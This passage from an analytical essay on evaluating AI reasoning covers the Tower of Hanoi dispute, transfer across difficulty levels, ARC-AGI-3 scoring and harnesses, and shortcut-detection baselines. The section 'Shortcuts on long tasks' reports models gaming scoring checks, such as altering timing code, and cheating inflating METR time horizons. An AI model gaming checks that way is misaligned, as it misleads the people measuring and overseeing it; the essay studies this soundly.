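Two other results seemed to show that the models had a deeper limitation than a tendency to make slips. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. And when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving skills and had trouble following logical steps.

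The reported collapse at 9 disks is close to what we would expect from a model whose accuracy per move stays constant. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks. If its errors were independent, that corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move, which predicts success rates of 43% with 7 disks, 3% with 9 and 0.1% with 10. At a 3% success rate, there is a roughly even chance of no successes in about 25 attempts.

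Giving the model the procedure didn't help, which also fits the accumulation of errors. If the model already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but occasionally loses track of a disk, telling it the method again won't prevent the slip. The textbook solution must appear many times in any large collection of training text. The test was weaker for Checker Jumping, because the supplied procedure was a backtracking search that tries every legal move. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the model still had most of the work to do.

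However, accumulated errors can't explain why the models did so much worse on River Crossing. Claude was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves. It failed River Crossing with 3 pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically went wrong at about the fourth. Its accuracy per move must have been far lower on River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this a case of missing knowledge or unfamiliar patterns. They therefore warn against comparing difficulty between puzzles.

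### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The study received wide press coverage and several rebuttals. Lawsen's was probably the most discussed, and Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. The rebuttal contains three main objections.

The most damaging criticism concerns River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues raised the number of pairs to six and more but kept a boat that holds three, which can't get more than five pairs across. The models therefore scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles in a revised version, but they maintain that the conclusion stands because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

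Lawsen also argues that the models ran into output length limits. At ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough to solve a puzzle with 12 disks but not 13. This limit affects only the largest puzzles, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before this point. Lawsen then suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

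This certainly happens, and a marking program that can't tell an abbreviated answer from a wrong one will misreport it. But it doesn't explain where the errors occur. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came after roughly 40 to 50 moves with 8 disks and after about 100 moves with 10. If a model makes an illegal move 45 moves into the solution, it has made a mistake in the part it wrote out, which abbreviating the rest doesn't explain.

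Shojaee and colleagues use these early errors as evidence against an output limit. They are good evidence for that, but they don't count against accumulation. At 99% accuracy per move, the first error comes after 100 moves on average, whether the whole solution takes 255 moves or 4,095. Accumulation fits less well with another finding, that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got through more than 100 moves with 10. A constant error rate predicts no such difference, except by chance. Chance differences can be large, though, because the position of the first error varies from run to run by about as much as its average.

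Responding to the suggestion that randomness in the models' answers caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. The model failed with 8 disks, slightly earlier than before, and they concluded that randomness isn't the main cause. But a model can still make errors at temperature zero, and it gives nearly the same answer every time. Since the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, the 25 runs amount to little more than one attempt, with mostly the same errors repeated.

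Finally, Lawsen objects that the models could solve much larger puzzles in another format. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, Claude, o3 and Gemini models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. Liu and Ran's models also did much better when they could write programs, but Lawsen's result is weaker evidence of understanding, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could write the program from memory. The experiment does show that the models knew the method, so they probably didn't fail with 8 disks for lack of that knowledge.

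The remaining dispute is mostly about which skill to test. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure by itself. They compare letting it write a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Lawsen wanted to know whether the model understands the problem. A model can have one ability without the other, just as a person who can explain long division may still get a 40-digit example wrong.

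### Tests after the dispute

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeats the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so the token budget wasn't the main reason for the failures.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of output length more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently at about 8 disks. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's complexity rather than the length of the output.

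The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. Splitting the answer into short pieces avoids the output limit, but the model still has to make all 255 moves without a mistake, so small errors add up as before. Short requests may even create a new difficulty, because a model that starts from the middle has to work out where it is in the pattern, which it could follow from the beginning if it wrote the solution in one go.

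Another version of the experiment, in which two copies of the model took turns, provides some evidence of this. They had trouble with as few as 4 disks. In most runs they made only legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. These failures look like a loss of direction, which accumulating slips wouldn't produce. Gemini used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, although each request was for only a few moves. So the prospect of a very long answer can't be the whole reason models write less reasoning when a puzzle is too hard for them.

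Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take about 200 moves. It struggled most with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat that holds three.

The large puzzle is easier because its boat holds four people, which is enough for two complete pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the rule about other people's agents is never broken. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check the rule after every crossing. A suite that ranked these puzzles by number of moves would therefore put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

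Gemini's success with 100 pairs also shows that it could write out about 200 moves correctly when the pattern was simple enough, so length alone can't explain its failures at the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves. Keeping track of the disks must carry a higher risk of error per move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) accordingly relates a puzzle's difficulty to three properties: how its solution length grows, how many moves are available at each step, and how local each move's changes are.

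The strongest evidence for accumulation again comes from *A model of errors in transformers*. The researchers asked models for only the first $c$ moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They varied $c$ but kept the puzzle the same size, which removes one of the ambiguities in the original experiment. They also labelled the disks in a random order instead of by size, so that a model couldn't copy a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed for large $c$, as Shojaee and colleagues had found, and the decline fitted the paper's model of small random errors. This fit shows that the collapse doesn't require a sudden failure of reasoning, though it can't rule out every other cause that grows with $c$, such as trouble with long texts.

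*LEAD* (2026) describes a way to distinguish two kinds of error that a score for the finished puzzle can't separate. The prompt gives the best strategy for the puzzle, and the model has to write down its move and the resulting position at every step. If the model makes a wrong move from a correct position, it has made an error of choice, and if it makes a correct move but writes down the wrong resulting position, it has lost track of the position.

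Some researchers still favour a memory limit as the explanation. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro. It attributes the sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi to solutions too long for the model to keep track of the position. That may be right, but the sharpness is not evidence for it, because a constant error rate per move produces an equally sharp drop. To support a memory limit, researchers would have to show that this error rate jumps at a certain length. GPT-4o Mini's abrupt failure at the fifth step of Patil and colleagues' sums is a much better candidate for some kind of threshold.

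Most of the detailed results come from models released in the first half of 2025. The size at which those models failed is weak evidence of where current ones would fail, because a model that makes a tenth as many errors per move can handle about three more disks.

### Does training on easy problems teach shortcuts?

A more direct way to study the role of cues is to train a model only on easy problems and test it on hard ones. If shortcuts can solve the easy problems, the model may learn them.

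In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort competition math problems into five levels, from the direct use of one rule to proofs from first principles. They trained separate copies of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each level, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then tested every copy on new problems from all five levels.

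The 3B model trained on the easiest level scored 97.5% on that level and 32.5% on the hardest. Chen and colleagues infer that it "relies on shallow heuristics that collapse under increased cognitive load". But the table also includes the model's scores from before this training, which change how to interpret this result.

| | 3B, easiest level | 3B, hardest level | 7B, easiest level | 7B, hardest level |
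|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the easiest level | 97.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Trained on the hardest level | 95% | 47.5% | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| No extra training | 92.5% | 22.5% | 97.5% | 50% |

Without the extra training, the 3B model's score fell by 70 points from the easiest level to the hardest. After training on the easiest level, it fell by 65 points. The training also raised the model's score on the hardest level by 10 points. If training on easy problems had replaced real skills with shortcuts, that score would probably have gone down, so the large drop between levels mostly reflects how hard the problems are for this model. The same training changed neither score for the 7B model.

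On the hardest level, the 3B model trained on the hardest problems scored 15 points higher than the one trained on the easiest. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that skills transfer from hard problems to easy ones but not the other way. However, all the scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 problems per level, so 15 points is six problems. The researchers also picked the best version of each trained model by its score on this same test, which favours the trained models over the untrained one. On another set of problems from the hardest level, the untrained 3B model scored 43.5% and the one trained on the easiest level scored 41%. The model trained on easy problems therefore did better than the untrained one on the first set of hard problems and worse on the second, and neither difference is large enough to mean much.

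The models may still be using shortcuts. A drop in performance from easy to hard items can't show whether they are, for the reasons in the first table of this section. A better test would keep the problems easy but change them so that the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues come closer to this in a separate experiment, in which they changed a rule in each problem and stated the new rule explicitly. For example, one problem asks for the number of divisors of 12 but tells the solver to add certain numbers that are normally multiplied. The correct answer under this rule is 5, but the model gave the ordinary answer, 6. The two models' scores fell from 64% to 36% and from 75% to 41%. This is decent evidence that they often apply a familiar procedure without accounting for the details of the problem. But the models in this experiment were trained on math problems of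 all levels, and without scores for the untrained models, we can't tell whether the training caused this.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with a different measure of difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of every item in six benchmarks by applying item response theory (IRT) to the answers of more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. They then divided each benchmark into ten equal-sized groups, from easiest to hardest, trained seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

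Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups but much worse from the middle of the scale upwards. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest items did worse on the easy ones than they had before training. The pattern was similar for models from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. One exception was GSM8K, where the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between levels and the Llama models hardly any.

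If harder items also required the skills needed for easier ones, training on hard items should usually help with easy ones. Kordi and colleagues found that it often doesn't, and conclude that a good score on hard benchmarks doesn't guarantee a good score on easy problems. This challenges the assumption that levels build on each other, at least when the levels come from IRT.

But the weak transfer could have other causes. The easy and hard groups may differ in subject as well as difficulty. Items with wrong answer keys, like those Land and Bikel found, will also end up in the hardest group, and training on wrong answers may well make a model worse at everything.

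The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained the models to imitate reference answers, which can lower performance regardless of the difficulty of the training problems. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B in a similar way on bare questions and answers from GSM8K, its score on new problems from the same benchmark fell from 83% to 17%. Using reinforcement learning on the same training problems instead raised the score to 87%. Kordi and colleagues' results are good evidence that training on one level is a poor way to improve on another, but weaker evidence about which skills an untrained model uses at each level.

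Kordi and colleagues also compared IRT difficulty with the number of reasoning steps. The correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, so competition problems with many steps were no harder for models than those with few. On such a benchmark, errors that accumulate from step to step can't be the main reason some problems are harder than others.

### Shortcuts on long tasks

Models can take shortcuts on complex tasks as well as simple ones, so success on a long, hard task is not necessarily good evidence of skill. Surface cues tend to run out as tasks get longer, but flaws in the scoring can remain. A model that finds a way to fool the final check can skip all the steps, however many there are. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might instead change the code that measures the time.

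METR ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not call any of these figures robust, and the two higher ones are far above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

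There is no clearly right way to score attempts in which a model cheats. Counting them as successes credits the model with skills it never used. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Leaving them out changes the mix of tasks, since a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

A calculation shows how cheating can lengthen a time horizon so much. Suppose a model honestly solves 90% of short tasks, 50% of medium ones and 5% of long ones, and exploits a scoring flaw in 30% of tasks at every length. If cheating counts as success, its scores are 93%, 65% and about 34%. Cheating raises the minimum score, as guessing can, and the task length at which the model scores 50% moves from medium towards long. If the model exploited flaws in 60% of tasks, its score would never fall below 60%, and its 50% time horizon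 would be infinite.

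## Levels that build on one another: ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, unlike in most of the suites described so far, a model has to solve each item to reach the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark in March 2026 as the successor to the grid puzzles of ARC and ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small video games, 25 of them public and 110 private. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. A player has at most seven kinds of action (five keys, an undo and a click on a cell), and the game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes mean or how to win.

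Each game has at least six levels, where a "level" is a single puzzle rather than a group of items. A player who gets stuck can restart the current level, which uses an action, but *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) notes that players cannot restart the whole game or go back to an earlier level.

The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial that lets the player find out what the controls do. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the earlier ones. In ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and transforms a symbol until it matches a goal. According to *Memento 3* (2026), fog on the last level hides everything except the player's immediate surroundings. In ft09, the player reproduces a pattern by clicking on tiles. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that later levels have controls that change several tiles at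 once.

### Combining mechanics instead of enlarging one

The foundation wants later levels to be harder because they require the player to combine what they learned earlier. It uses the term "anti-pattern" for games that have a single mechanic and get harder only by making the levels bigger.

The paper states this principle without arguing for it at length, but it follows from the benchmark's purpose, which is to test how efficiently a player learns something new. If every level were a larger maze, the player would learn everything on the first one, and the rest would test whether it can carry out the same procedure for longer. The Tower of Hanoi has this problem, because solving it with an extra disk takes more moves but no new idea.

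Combining mechanics should also help satisfy the assumption that harder levels need the skills of the easier ones. Some evidence supports this. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) studied the programs AI agents wrote while playing the public games. On level 5 of the game su15, one agent wrote a simulator of the game. For level 6, it kept five functions that contained the game's rules and replaced four that described level 5.

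But what a player learns on one level can also be wrong on a later one. In m0r0, the direction that brings two markers together on level 4 is wrong on level 5, so even a player who learned level 4 perfectly starts level 5 with a false belief. The correct direction reverses again on level 6.

Because this design changes several things at once, a model that fails level 3 could have failed because of the new mechanic, its combination with an old one, or the longer solution. The levels do get longer. In vc33, for example, people need fewer than 5 actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. ARC-AGI-3 wasn't built to separate these causes, as OpenExempt could by varying one factor at a time.

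### Safeguards against luck

Agents could make progress by trial and error in a 2025 preview of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledges that some of the early games were "too friendly to random search". The winning agent, StochasticGoose, learned which actions changed the picture, so it explored more efficiently than it would have by choosing at random. It completed 18 levels with about 256,000 actions.

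For the full benchmark, the foundation therefore tested the games with programs that choose actions at random. In a first run of up to 50,000 steps, a program should not beat any level. In a second run of 1,000,000 steps, every level except the tutorials must remain unbeaten. Another program maps the positions a player can reach and the actions that connect them. The foundation uses this map to calculate, or at least bound, the chance that random play wins. The limit is 1 in 10,000.

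Random play wins the first level of ls20 exactly 1 time in 355, about 28 times as often as the limit allows. At this rate, a random player has an even chance of winning at least once in about 246 attempts. The stated limit has no exception for tutorials, but the paper says elsewhere that occasional lucky wins on them are acceptable.

The checks are much more reassuring for later levels. If one attempt takes 100 actions, a run of 1,000,000 steps contains 10,000 attempts. If random play beat a level more than 3 times in 10,000 on average, it would have less than a 5% chance of failing every attempt in the run. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a model reaching level 5.

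However, tests with random play can't rule out that a model will win with a wrong theory of the game. Unlike a random player, a model usually has a theory, and a wrong one may still lead it straight to the objects that matter and let it win for a reason unrelated to the real rules.

### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the paper's formula for the level score is

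$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level. The foundation stops official runs at five times the baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

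Each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, and it can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The table shows what a model scores in a five-level game if it matches the human baseline on every level it completes.

| Levels completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
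| ARC-AGI-3 weights | 6.7% | 20% | 40% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The weights are meant to limit the credit for levels that a model could win by chance. (The paper's formula assumes five levels, although its own rules require at least six. With six levels, clearing the first two would earn 14%.)

The paper is also inconsistent about the limit of 1.15. In the formula, the limit applies before squaring, so a level can score up to 1.15², or 132%. The text gives the maximum as 115%, as do ARC Prize's documentation and the formula in *Schema* (2026). The difference matters only for strong players. If a model needs half as many actions as people on the first four of five levels and twice as many on the last, its game score is 96.5% when the limit is applied before squaring and 85% when it is applied after.

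The squaring and the weights push weak players' scores towards zero. A model that cleared only the first level of every game, at half the human pace, would score about 0.9% if each game had seven levels. This example supports the argument in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, that the metric is informative mainly near human performance.

momom2 also objects to the comparison between models below 1% and people at "100%". The 100% means that at least two people, out of about ten, solved each game. It isn't an average score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many levels people completed in each public game. Ten people played ka59, which has seven levels. Three completed all of them, one completed six, one completed five, two completed only the first, and three completed none. Even if all ten had played as efficiently as possible, their average score would be at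 most 44%. That is still far above what models scored at the time, so the gap was real but smaller than the slogan suggests.

### "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game"

A model carries its ideas from one level to the next, so an evaluator can see how success on one level affects its play on the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote out the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 doesn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysis of that model relies on separate runs in which it was prompted to explain itself.

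ARC Prize found three common kinds of failure. In the most common, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus knew by step 6 that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to reproduce a target picture. Another was mistaking a game for a familiar one, as when GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout.

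The third kind, which ARC Prize calls "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game", is the most important for graded evaluations. In ka59, Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported the active character, but the first level was simple enough for this theory to work, and Opus cleared it in 37 actions. The second level required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus kept clicking on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

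Opus also failed the second level of ar25, but there it had understood the first. It correctly saw that movements were mirrored, and on level 2 it even discovered the new mechanic, a mirror axis that the player can move. Then it drifted into invented rules about punching holes. ARC Prize treats the two games as examples of the same failure. For someone trying to locate a gap in ability, they are quite different:

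| | ka59 | ar25 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | cleared with a wrong theory | cleared with a right theory |
| Level 2 | failed | failed |
| Actions on level 1, compared with the human baseline | about 1.3 times as many | about 4.3 times as many |
| Game score | 2.04% | 0.15% |

(The third row is calculated from the game scores and the number of levels.) Opus scored higher on the game it had misunderstood. The mistake was visible only on level 2 and in the written reasoning, not in Opus's success or efficiency on level 1.

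ARC Prize gives examples of this failure but doesn't count how often it happened. Wu and colleagues describe an early version of their agent that cleared the first level of wa30 using a theory of "pushable boxes" and failed the second because it relied on that theory again. People may fail this way too. Two of the seven people who cleared the first level of ka59 got no further, but nobody recorded what they believed about the game.

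### From under 1% to 99.9%

Scores rose quickly after that. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The previous record was 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI objected that the official *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its actions, had held its model back. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of two general settings that keep earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. In an example OpenAI chose, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82 with these settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. An evaluator who saw only the official results would have concluded that no leading model could get past level 1.

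The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with these settings. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that software made for the benchmark is off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for the semi-private games at six settings of reasoning effort:

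| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The Provider Adapter harness is not built around solutions to the games, and the same model played in both conditions. The results show that Astra could work out nearly all the games when it kept its reasoning but often failed when it had to rely on its own notes. Which score is more relevant depends on whether the target skill includes deciding what to write down.

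With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In the replays, ARC Prize saw that Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand of its own, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and another for moving patrols.

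ARC Prize presents these notes as examples and doesn't report how often their rules matched the real ones. The sequence of levels does provide some evidence that they matched. A model with a wrong theory can pass one forgiving level, as Opus 4.7 did, but it is much less likely to pass six or more levels that add new mechanics, in nearly all of 55 games, while using fewer actions than most people.

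It is still unclear how far the ability extends beyond games of this type. Models developed after March 2026 may have trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that one such game could be an isolated setback. That is reasonable, and settling the question would take results from many more unfamiliar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

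In the newest result, from an October 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues report seven runs on the public games with agents that could write and run code. One run with Opus 5 cleared all 183 levels and scored 99.95%. The foundation doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress, because the public games are easier and developers can prepare for them.

### What the sequence adds and what it confounds

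A sorted list of separate items shows which ones a model can solve, while a sequence of levels that build on one another also shows what the model learns from solving them. In all three of Wu and colleagues' runs, Opus 5 carried the direction from level 4 of m0r0 into level 5, where it was wrong. In two runs, the model then treated the direction as a setting and tried both values on level 6. In the third, it only corrected the value, carried the correction into level 6 and was wrong again. The third run was the one that cleared all 183 levels, so even a nearly perfect score doesn't show that a model learned a rule in its most general form.

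Because the levels come in sequence, each one also tests whether the model understood the one before. If the second level of ka59 had been a separate item, a model might have approached it afresh and solved it, and no one would have noticed its wrong theory of the first level.

But the same carry-over makes failures harder to interpret. Opus may have failed level 2 of ka59 because it couldn't have worked out the real mechanic anyway, or because its false belief from level 1 got in the way. A model that forgets what it learned on level 1 can also look as if it never learned it. Instructions also matter. The description in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) includes a useful hint, missing from the official prompt, that later levels often extend earlier mechanics.

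The most serious confound is that a model stopped early never attempts the later levels. If it gets stuck on level 2 of a seven-level game, it scores zero on levels 3 to 7, which carry 89% of the weight, even though it might have solved some of them. Of the 11 people who played the game cd82, eight completed all six levels and the other three completed at most two, so the hard part came early for people.

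Requiring models to clear levels in sequence also hides mistakes in the order of difficulty. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can't clear level 5 of a game without clearing level 4, so no record can show a model passing level 5 but failing level 4, which would suggest that level 5 is easier. Every record within a game therefore fits a Guttman scale, whether or not the later levels are harder.

This also affects statistical estimates of difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* fits a Rasch model to the results of five AI models on the public games. It covers 117 of the 183 levels, because none of the five models reached the other 66. The Rasch model predicts success on held-out results very well, with an AUC of 0.965. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure.) Some of that accuracy may come from the sequence of levels. Counting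 unreached levels as failures would make later levels look harder than earlier ones even if they aren't. Leaving them out would make the estimated difficulty of a late level depend only on the models that were good enough to reach it.

The human baseline has a similar bias. Seven people set the baseline for the first level of ka59, but only the three best players of that game set it for the last. A model that matches the baseline throughout is therefore being compared with a stronger group on the last level.

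An evaluator could reduce these problems by changing where the model starts. The foundation's software can already replay recorded solutions, so it could play the first two levels of a game for the model and let the model take over at the third, much like a scaffolded variant. If the model then succeeds, it had a specific problem with an earlier level. The evaluator could also start a fresh copy of the model on level 2. If the copy does better than the model that played level 1, the theory that the first model carried over from level 1 probably caused its failure.

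## Tests that separate skill from surface cues

Two hypothetical models each scored 85%, 55% and 29% on the three levels of the same suite. One had part of the target skill, and the other had only learned to pick options that repeat a word from the question, which are often right. An evaluator can tell them apart by writing two new versions of every item. In the first, no option repeats a word from the question. In the second, if the right option originally repeated a word, a wrong option repeats it instead. HANS reversed the word-overlap cue in this way for half of its pairs.

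| Level | Original items, both models | Cue removed, model without the skill | Cue reversed, model without the skill | Either new version, model with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 25% | 5% | 85% |
| Medium | 55% | 25% | 15% | 55% |
| Hard | 29% | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Without the cue, the unskilled model guesses on every item and scores 25% at every level. With the cue reversed, it picks the wrong option on 80% of the easy items and guesses on the other 20%, so it scores 5% on them, which is worse than guessing. The skilled model's scores stay the same in both tests.

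The evaluator has to run this check at each level. On the hard items, removing the cue lowers the unskilled model's score by only 4 points, and it would take about 1,100 items in each version for that drop to reach two standard errors. Someone who tested 100 hard items would probably conclude that the cue didn't matter. On the easy items, 20 would be plenty. But checking only the easy level can also mislead, because a model may have the skill for easy items and rely on the cue for medium ones. Its scores would then make its limit look one level higher than it is.

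All this assumes that the evaluator knows what the cue is. Usually they have to find it first.

### Withholding part of the item

A *partial-input baseline* is a model's score when the evaluator withholds a part of each item that the model should need, such as the question, the image or the passage. The evaluator doesn't have to write new items or know in advance what the cue might be. At each level, the evaluator compares this score with the score expected from guessing and with the model's score on the complete items.

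*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tests models on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams, with and without the passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.3% correctly with them and 67.4% without. After a correction for guessing, it kept 59% of its accuracy when the passages were removed, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, kept 44%. The models could have used general knowledge, cues in the options, or memory of the questions, which have been public since 2017.

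Guessing doesn't always score 25% on four-option items, because many models favour certain positions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models only the options from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%. It answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them, so this habit alone would give it 28.7%. Most of its margin over 25% can therefore be explained by position preference rather than by options that leak the answer.

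When the right answer is put in each of the four positions in turn, a model that ignores what the options say will average exactly 25%, however strongly it favors one position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% when the right answer was at A and 65% when it was at D. Its average across the four positions was 36%, so its answers also depended on what the options said.

The partial-input baseline needs to cover every level for the same reason as the rewritten items. Balepur and colleagues compared normal and options-only scores on grade-school, college and graduate questions. Seeing the question helped the models a lot at the first two levels. On the graduate questions, it made little difference to GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R when they answered without reasoning first, so cues in the options could account for most of their normal scores at that level. The gap between their normal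 and options-only scores widened when they were allowed to reason.

A baseline can score near chance even when the items contain cues, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The researchers added one code word to each sentence so that neither word revealed the label alone, but the two together always did. A model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, even though a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either.

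The repeated-word cue in the invented suite is of this kind. Accuracy on an options-only test would be 25% at every level, so the test would miss the cue. Shuffling the words of the question would expose it, because the question would stop making sense but the repeated word would remain.

### Checking whether the model uses the cue

A high partial-input score doesn't show that a model relies on the cue when it has the whole item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a nearly perfect cue that leading models hardly used.

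The benchmark consists of logs from an AI agent playing a text game. Its makers inserted one error into each log, and the model under test has to name the faulty step. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the error. A model can therefore get 310 of the 311 logs right by picking the last step that has reasoning, regardless of what the steps say.

GPT-4.1 scored only 59%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, through to the end of the log. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. Xu and Gao also trained two small Qwen models on the benchmark's answers. These models scored at least 99.7% on the original logs, but 31 to 99 points lower when the reasoning continued past the error.

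The added text could have made the task harder for any model. As a control, Xu and Gao tested a simple classifier that reads one step at a time and so can't see where the reasoning stops. It lost 9 points, so the added text may explain all of GPT-4.1's and Claude's small losses, but not all of the losses of the trained models, which would have ranked first on a leaderboard.

An evaluator can sometimes get this information without changing any items, by looking at those where the cue gives the wrong answer. On another benchmark of faulty logs, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees only one turn at a time each found the error in 82 of 163 cases, but only 36 of these were the same cases. GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the logs that the classifier got wrong, slightly more than its overall 50%, so its successes didn't depend on the words the classifier used. This method needs enough items where the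 cue fails, and the text-game logs had only one.

### Matched variants

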